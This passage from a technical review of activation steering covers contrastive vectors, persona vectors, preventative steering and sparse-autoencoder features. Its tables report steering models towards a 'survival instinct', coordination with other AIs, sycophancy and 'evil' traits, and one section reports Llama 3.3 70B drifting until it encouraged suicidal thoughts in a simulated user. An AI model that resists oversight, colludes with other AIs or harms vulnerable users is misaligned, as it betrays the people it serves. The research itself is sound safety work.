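Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the questions they had used to make the vectors. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics cards, while making a vector took less than five minutes on one and required no backward pass. The table compares the two methods on open-ended questions, using GPT-4's ratings.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Fine-tuning | Both |
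|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| "Survival instinct" | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning had the stronger effect on five of the seven behaviours, even though the researchers had not tuned its settings. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised the rating further on three.

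They present sycophancy as a case where fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions failed to carry over to free text while the vector succeeded. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic answer on only 44 per cent of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is below chance. Because the training failed even on multiple-choice questions, this case is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning generalises.

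"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" concludes that steering has no significant effect on MMLU. Each question was reduced to two options, and the score was the probability that the 13-billion-weight model gave to the right one. The model scored 0.63 without steering, 0.59 to 0.65 with the vectors added, and 0.57 to 0.64 with them subtracted. A model that knew nothing could score 0.50, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin above that level. Six of the seven vectors lowered the score when subtracted.

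### Persona vectors

CAA needs hundreds of questions with suitable answers for each behaviour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this work with their persona vectors method, which starts from a written description of a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". *Persona Matters* (2026) and *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) follow this method, which has four main steps.

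1. A language model reads the description and writes system prompts that call for the trait, others that call for its opposite, and questions likely to bring it out. *Persona Matters* uses five prompts for each side and 20 questions.
2. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100 and discards those that do not show what the prompt asked for. *Persona Matters* requires at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.
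4. The researchers average the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers and subtract the mean without the trait from the mean with it.

The contrast now comes from whole answers instead of a single letter. The recorded activations are therefore closer to those the model has while it writes, but the pairs are less closely matched than CAA's near-perfect ones, because evil and kind answers may also differ in length or tone. The choice of model for writing the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) used several models for this, including small open ones, and the resulting vectors still worked on LLaMA-3-8B.

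Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the method to map 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one that resisted steering, while gpt-oss-20b had 29, 18 and 5. gpt-oss-20b would not write the examples needed for the remaining trait, "evil". All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The labels partly reflect the scale, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points.

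Like the reading vectors of Zou and colleagues, a persona vector can also measure how far the model has moved towards the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues used these measurements to predict how fine-tuning on a narrow task would change a model's personality.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to a model's usual character. They had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They then subtracted the average activations over the roles from the average for the model's normal answers to get the "Assistant Axis". Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while conversations about the model's own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users moved them away from it.

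In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted along the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user. Keeping the activation within its normal range along the axis made the replies less harmful. This method resembles clamping. Unlike plain activation addition, it changes nothing while the activation stays within that range.

### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering. If fine-tuning data might make a model evil, for example, the developer adds the evil vector to the model's activations throughout training and removes it afterwards. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait, so gradient descent changes the weights less to produce it. The vector is computed by subtraction, as in CAA, but here it works only in combination with optimisation.

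Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding the vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2. They fine-tuned the model on moderately or intensely evil answers and had GPT-4.1-mini score its later answers from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No protection | Vector during training |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 |

Random vectors and a sycophancy vector of the same length left 98 and 95 per cent of the trait in place, respectively, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. Higher coefficients gave nearly complete protection but also interfered with learning harmless things from the same data. When every evil answer was in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals, and the protected model wrote 50.8 per cent.

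Prompts can also limit how much of a trait a model learns. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to show the trait, which is later removed. When the prompts interfered with learning the capitals about as much as the vector did, they also worked about as well, lowering the score on intensely evil data to 31.6. But when Grant and colleagues took a model that had already learned the trait and continued training it on intensely evil data, the vector reduced its final evil score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts reduced it by less than one. A single fixed prompt worked better than the rotating set they used here, but it still affected an existing trait much less than the vector did.

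The usual explanation, that the vector merely supplies the trait, doesn't fully account for these results. If it were right, the vector should make the evil answers easier to predict, but at effective strengths it can make them harder to predict. Grant and colleagues found that ordinary training on evil data pushes activations towards the evil direction, while training with the vector pushes them away from it. That would explain why the method can remove an existing trait. But blocking the push away from the evil direction weakened the protection without eliminating it, so something else must also contribute.

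### Changes to the recipe in 2026

Choosing a layer used to mean steering at each one and comparing the results. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, choose it from the activations that produced the vector. At each layer they project the positive and negative examples onto v and compute

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

which is large when the two groups lie far apart relative to their spread. They tested this on five of the CAA behaviours with three newer models. Trying all 22 candidate layers at five coefficients takes 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs and achieved a median of 83 per cent of the best possible gain. Trying the top three layers takes 15 runs and achieved 97 per cent.

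They also built vectors from full answers and compared three ways of recording the activation: averaged over the answer, at its last token, and at the last token before the answer begins. The top three layers gave a median of 90 to 100 per cent of the best gain, depending on how the activation was recorded. For base models, which continue text instead of answering questions, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and has the model continue a sentence that begins "If Alex".

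Other changes address confounds. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares the target with the average of many classes instead of a single opposite, then suppresses directions in which the other classes also vary, using a formula rather than gradient descent. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a difference in means into several directions, some of which have a more consistent meaning than the original vector.

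Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* how much the source of the contrast can matter. They steered four models towards or away from risk, then gave them personality questionnaires and two gambling games. Vectors from descriptions of personality, including one made with the persona-vector recipe, made the models describe themselves as bolder but not play more boldly. These vectors clearly beat random vectors in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 game tests.

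Vectors from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both, but kept only 32 per cent of their effect on the games once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for large numbers. Vectors that contrasted the model's own cautious and risky choices changed how it played in all 16 tests. Only 7 per cent of their effect carried over from one game to the other, so these vectors did not capture a general taste for risk either.

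## Sparse-autoencoder features as steering vectors

A contrast pair gives only one direction, and someone has to think of the contrast first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or even millions of directions from a model's activations on ordinary text, and each can be used as a steering vector.

### Superposition

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that models do this by giving features nearly perpendicular directions.

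A space of 1,600 dimensions, the width of GPT-2-XL, can hold only 1,600 directions that are all exactly at right angles, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, because the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√1,600 = 0.025. Suppose a later layer uses a dot product to read one feature with a strength of 1. Every other active feature of the same strength shifts the reading by about 0.025, sometimes up and sometimes down, so k of them shift it by about 0.025·√k. That is 0.25 for 100 active features and 2.5 for 10,000, which is larger than the signal itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This seems plausible for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with bridges, immunology or errors in code.

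Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts. Templeton and colleagues checked that their SAE's features were not just copies of individual neurons. In a random sample of features, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE is a network with two layers. For an activation x, the encoder computes one number per feature,

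z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where e_i is the feature's encoder vector, b_i is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. These numbers form the sparse code, so called because nearly all of them are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ z_i · d_i

Here d_i is the feature's decoder vector and b_dec an offset common to all activations. Gradient descent fits the encoder and decoder together to minimise

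‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

averaged over many recorded activations. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose three features have decoder vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation is (2, 0). Twice the first vector rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does three times the first plus the other two. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature.

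Training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each z_i in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead keep every decoder vector at length 1.

The penalty in the formula has the unwanted side effect of shrinking the activations that remain, so newer designs restrict how many features are active. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

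Training an SAE doesn't require labels. It usually doesn't require a backward pass through the language model either, because the SAE learns to reconstruct recorded activations, not the model's output. For a few of their SAEs, McDougall and colleagues end training with a brief phase that uses gradients from the language model's predictions.

### Why the decoder vector is the one to add

Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which gives its contribution to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that only the decoder vector can be expected to represent the feature cleanly, because a good detector must also account for whatever might be mistaken for the feature.

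Suppose two features have overlapping decoder vectors, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). A detector for feature 1 that does not respond to feature 2 must be at right angles to d_2, such as (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with d_1 and 0 with d_2. Adding d_1 to an activation raises feature 1 without changing feature 2. Adding the detector is the same as adding 1.56·d_1 − 0.94·d_2, so it would also lower feature 2.

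A probe is also a detector, which may be why Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B less well with a probe's weights than with a difference in averages.

### Clamping is activation addition with a varying coefficient

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping, which means setting one feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs. The procedure looks more complicated than adding a vector, but it reduces to that. First write the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term r:

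x = b_dec + Σ z_i · d_i + r

Then replace z_f, the activation of the chosen feature f, with the value a, and leave everything else, including r, as it was. Only one term of the sum changes, from z_f·d_f to a·d_f, so the new activation is

x' = x + (a − z_f) · d_f

This is activation addition, with the decoder vector as the steering vector and a − z_f as the coefficient. If a equals z_f, the activations don't change. They would change if the model received only the edited reconstruction, because every forward pass would then lose the reconstruction error r. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, r accounts for up to 35 per cent of the variance of the activations.

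The simpler alternative is to add a fixed multiple, a, of the decoder vector d_f, regardless of how active the feature already is. Suppose a is 100, the lowest value that Jørgensen and Hansen tried on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The last two columns show how much of d_f the sum contains.

| Activation z_f before | Clamping to 100 adds | Fixed multiple adds | After clamping | After fixed multiple |
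|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100·d_f | 100·d_f | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 97·d_f | 100·d_f | 100 | 103 |

At this strength, clamping a feature is almost the same as adding a fixed vector, but the two methods differ when a is small. Clamping to 0 adds nothing where the feature is inactive and −3·d_f where its activation is 3, so it removes the feature only where it occurs. A fixed vector cannot do this, because subtracting 3·d_f everywhere would also push the activations in the direction of −d_f at every token where the feature is absent.

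Clamping fixes one term in the sum, but running the encoder on x' would give feature f a value of exactly a only in special cases. The values of other features whose encoder vectors overlap with d_f would also change. A later layer may respond to that overlap in the same way, so steering with a single feature does not guarantee that only one concept changes.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, added a fixed multiple of the steering vector at every step while Gemma 2 models solved mathematics problems. The models sometimes ended up repeating a single word, such as "Since". To fix this, Xie started with a large coefficient and reduced it as the answer grew longer. Clamping a feature to a high value would presumably cause the same problem, since it adds nearly the same amount at each step.

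### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suggested in 2022 that SAEs could take features out of superposition. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on language models. Both groups used the ReLU encoder and the penalty on total activity. The Anthropic team used a tiny one-layer model, and its features mostly reflected simple patterns, such as Arabic script or the nouns that tend to follow "the" in a text about biology. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a large model.

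In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported training three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time.

| Features in the dictionary | Share of dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 per cent | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35 per cent | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65 per cent | About 12 million |

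A dead feature is one that was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each of the three SAEs.

The researchers named features by looking at the texts that activated them most. One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about it in other languages. It also responded strongly to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Its weak activations were often on text about other San Francisco landmarks. Another feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. The researchers concluded that this feature represents errors in code.

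Such examples show what activates a feature but not how it affects the model. To test this, the researchers clamped features at every token to multiples of their highest activations in the SAE's training data.

| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have |
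| Code error | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 | Claimed that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3 |

With one more change to the prompt, clamping the error feature to −5 made the model rewrite the code without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt. In the addition example, the model's explanation matched its wrong answer, describing the function as returning the sum of its inputs. The feature had therefore changed how the model treated the function, not just which digit it output.

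Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to clamp a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10. Values around 100 in either direction made the model write nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that large values are necessary because related features normally become active together, and clamping changes only one of them. The encoder never produces a negative activation, so clamping a feature to −5 gives it a value it would not have on any text.

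In these units, the bridge feature's activation lies between 0 and 1 on the training data, so clamping it to 10 adds its decoder vector with a coefficient between 9 and 10 at every token. The best-known example of clamping is therefore very close to adding one constant vector.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference vectors in seven cases. They computed each difference vector from one or two positive examples and one or two negative ones, subtracting the negative examples' average activation at the last token from the positive examples' average. The difference vector steered about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature was useful in the other five cases, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

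This comparison is biased towards features, because the researchers picked the seven cases for having worked with feature steering, and a vector from one or two pairs is the weakest kind of difference in means. They acknowledge that such vectors might do as well as features, or better, if built from more examples. They think features are useful mainly because they reveal concepts nobody had thought to specify.

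### Golden Gate Claude

In the week the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives some typical replies. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024).

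Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a role nor fine-tuned it, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the activations. That describes the intervention fairly but not its effect, since a change along one direction altered replies about money, love and pelicans. A user who wanted the model to know more about the Golden Gate Bridge, or to mention it only when relevant, would have had to find a much lower setting, if one existed.

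The demonstration made steering widely known but included no measurements. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, describes the original paper's steering experiments as qualitative.

### Dictionaries for open models

Anthropic's dictionaries work only with Anthropic's model, which outsiders cannot run, so most other researchers use dictionaries for open-weight models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in 2024. Llama Scope, from the same year, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

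Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer, with dictionaries of 16,000 or 256,000 features. They also trained residual-stream SAEs with a million features at four layers of each model. They made a version of each SAE for the chat model by training the original further on chat data.

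In May 2026 the Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, a set of sparse autoencoders for all layers of seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights. Their dictionaries contain 32,000 to 128,000 features. Six of the seven models are base models, and their features may not carry over to the chat versions that someone might want to steer.

These dictionaries take a lot of resources to train and store. For Qwen3-8B, an SAE has 65,536 features, each with an encoder and a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers, which makes about 537 million weights. One SAE for each of the 36 layers brings the total to about 19 billion, more than twice the size of the language model. Open Source For You, a trade magazine, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained weights. McDougall and colleagues themselves note that high-quality SAEs require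 a lot of resources compared with steering vectors.

### Searching a catalogue instead of writing a prompt

Unlike ActAdd, this method uses gradient descent, but only to train the SAE once per model and layer. The training objective does not target any behaviour that a user might later want. After training, a vector for another behaviour requires no more gradient descent, because it is already a column of the decoder.

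An SAE has far more parameters than a single steering vector found by gradient search, but it is trained only to reconstruct activations, so it cannot have been fitted to make Claude describe itself as a bridge. The choice of feature still leaves some room for chance. Someone who tries enough of the 12 million live features will find striking outputs, so one success is weak evidence of how a typical feature behaves.

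With a contrast pair, the user writes the texts, and subtracting their activations always gives a vector, though it may be a bad one. A dictionary user instead has to find an existing feature, either by comparing feature activations on two sets of texts or by searching descriptions written by a language model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many open dictionaries, lets visitors search these descriptions for Gemma 3 27B or open a feature by its number.

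The search can also start from a fault in the model's output. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by their activation on that answer, found a highly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. In another, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These are single cases, so they don't show how often the approach works. In the first, though, the researchers didn't have to guess the cause before looking for it, as they would have with a contrast pair.

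### Concepts without a feature

A sparse autoencoder can supply steering vectors only for the features in its dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

The gaps depend mostly on how often a concept appears in text. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually did not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features to have the same chance.

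A sparse autoencoder that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. To steer with them, however, the user would have to find and combine several features, whereas a contrast pair about the city requires none.

SAEs can lack features for common concepts too. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features that represent particular languages in Llama Scope. They kept features that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a language and discarded any that were just as consistently active on random tokens. This left fewer than five features per language. For Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, the top feature was strongly active on its own language and almost inactive on the others. For English, the top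 feature was barely active, and removing the English features hardly affected the model's predictions. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model represents general concepts partly in English, and that this makes it hard for an SAE to separate English from the content.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The eleven point in similar directions but represent narrower concepts. The smallest dictionary may therefore work better for steering towards the city as a whole, even though it is the least complete. The training objective does not identify the right level of detail.

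A related problem is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The first feature may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" correspond to two perpendicular directions, g and s, each of length 1, and the activation on the token "lion" is g + s. If each direction has its own feature, both features have an activation of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the lion feature instead has the decoder vector (g + s)/√2, it can reconstruct the token's activation exactly on its own, with a feature activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The word "lion"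 always starts with L, so s never occurs without g, and merging them doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate.

Both features then become less reliable for steering. The lion vector also pushes towards words that start with L. Clamping the general feature to zero to remove the property has no effect on "lion", because that feature is already inactive there and the lion vector still contains g.

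### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs found the features a model really uses, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. To match features, which have no fixed order, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a different one in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

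The two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. The two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the proportion of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A user who wanted the legal feature would have found it in only one of the two training runs.

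The design of the SAE affects these numbers. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders, had found that runs shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones, and that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

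Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training on more data makes SAE features more stable. They trained SAEs on different amounts of text and matched the features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of features matched after training on 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so a low reconstruction error does not show that individual features are stable. More data did not reliably reduce feature absorption.

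Two dictionaries can differ feature by feature and still span many of the same subspaces. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features fall into small groups, each spanning a subspace that recurs from run to run. If so, two SAEs may span the same plane with different pairs of decoder vectors, and a vector from one would be a linear combination of two from the other.

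Such a vector can still steer well, because steering requires only that later layers respond to it. But its success does not show that the model itself uses that direction as a unit. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues released several training runs of one SAE configuration at selected layers, so users can check whether a feature they want to steer with appears in more than one run.

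## Choosing the feature and combining features with contrast pairs

An SAE feature that has a clear description and appears in every training run can still be a poor choice for steering. The description usually comes from the texts that activate the feature. Steering depends on how adding the feature's decoder vector affects what the model writes, and that effect may not match the description.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". They amplified it while the model continued "She saw a". At a low strength nothing changed, at a medium strength the sentence mentioned a teacher, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", with an occasional "primary". The feature seems to encode that the current word is "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word. Turner and colleagues'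 wedding vector had a similar effect when they added it at the end of a prompt.

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found a feature that is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder vector made Gemma 2 2B write the digits of years. They picked this example for its clarity but found others, such as a feature for the word "say" whose vector made "hello" more common.

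### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues wanted to find the features that produce a concept without generating text for each one. They used the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final activation and computes a score for every vocabulary token. For a feature with decoder vector d, the scores are

ℓ = W · LN(d)

where LN is the model's final normalisation and W contains the unembedding vectors. Call the 20 highest-scoring tokens L. For the "primary" feature, the top five are all spellings of "primary".

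The input score compares L with the tokens that activate the feature. From each of 20 to 100 sentences, the researchers take the token with the highest activation. If T is the set of these tokens,

S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

The output score compares L with the model's predictions. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and find the token in L that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they compute

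P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

and S_out is P with the feature amplified minus P without. The rank makes little difference. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is 0.9996 for a token ranked hundredth, so the score is close to the probability that the token gains.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature from layer 22 whose top tokens are spellings of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this second feature at a suitable strength made the model write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

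In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to produce words that often accompany the feature's concept. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

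The output score measures whether a feature produces text that matches its own top tokens, so a feature with a low score can still have an effect. The "primary" feature, for example, makes the model write about school, but "school" is not among its top tokens.

Without filtering by output score, 20-token completions contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no clear difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list.

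A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the score is their harmonic mean. The table shows results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in the original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
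| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the abstract, the researchers claim a two- to threefold improvement, using the original benchmark as the baseline. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest their unfiltered run scored higher than the original because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable.

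The filter also changes which concepts are in the average, because it drops a concept whose feature scores badly instead of finding a better feature for it. A user who wants that concept learns only that the feature won't work.

The output score needs no labelled texts. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card, or roughly 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

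### Whether interpretable features steer better

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well people or language models can describe its features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested whether this interpretability predicts how well the SAE steers. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which of 14 other passages activated the feature. They measured steering by the AxBench scores of 100 features per SAE.

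They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is, ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was a τ of 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where about 50 features were active per token and τ was 0.54. When 520 or more features were active, τ was close to zero or negative.

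This comparison of whole dictionaries shows that more interpretable ones are slightly more likely to steer well, but it doesn't test whether the more interpretable features within one dictionary steer better than the rest.

Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to select features. They amplify a feature after the prompt "From my experience," and measure the change in

C = −log p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplification raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls by 1.39. They prefer features that change C the most in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores which token became more probable, so it finds features with strong effects whether or not they match their descriptions.

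| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper gives the average improvement over the output score as 52.52 per cent, but the gains calculated from these averages are 41, 37 and 13 per cent. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the reported gains are probably larger than a new user would get. Even the best score is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

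After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. However, they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected features.

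### Selecting a feature with its neighbours

The scores above rate each feature separately, but an SAE may split a concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) builds on methods that combine many features. These methods run the SAE on positive and negative texts, rank the features by how much their activations differ between the two groups, and keep the top k. To get the steering vector, they multiply each feature's decoder vector by the feature's average activation, then subtract the sum for the negative features from the sum for the positive ones.

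Increasing the number of top-ranked features from 100 to 1,500 did not steadily improve steering. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100, so choosing features by rank alone did not give the best set.

Their method changes the selection as follows.

1. Take the top 2k features as a pool.
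2. Go down the ranking, adding each feature to a core set together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.
3. Stop when the core features and neighbours add up to k.
4. Multiply each neighbour's activation by its similarity to the closest core feature, so that distant neighbours count for less.

They tested it with four ranking methods on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The three tasks were following the given context when it contradicts what the model has learned, making reviews more positive, and avoiding toxic text. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points. Seventeen of the gains were statistically significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, was on avoiding toxic text with Llama 2. On that task, the same ranking method made Llama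 2 stop producing meaningful text at higher values of k.

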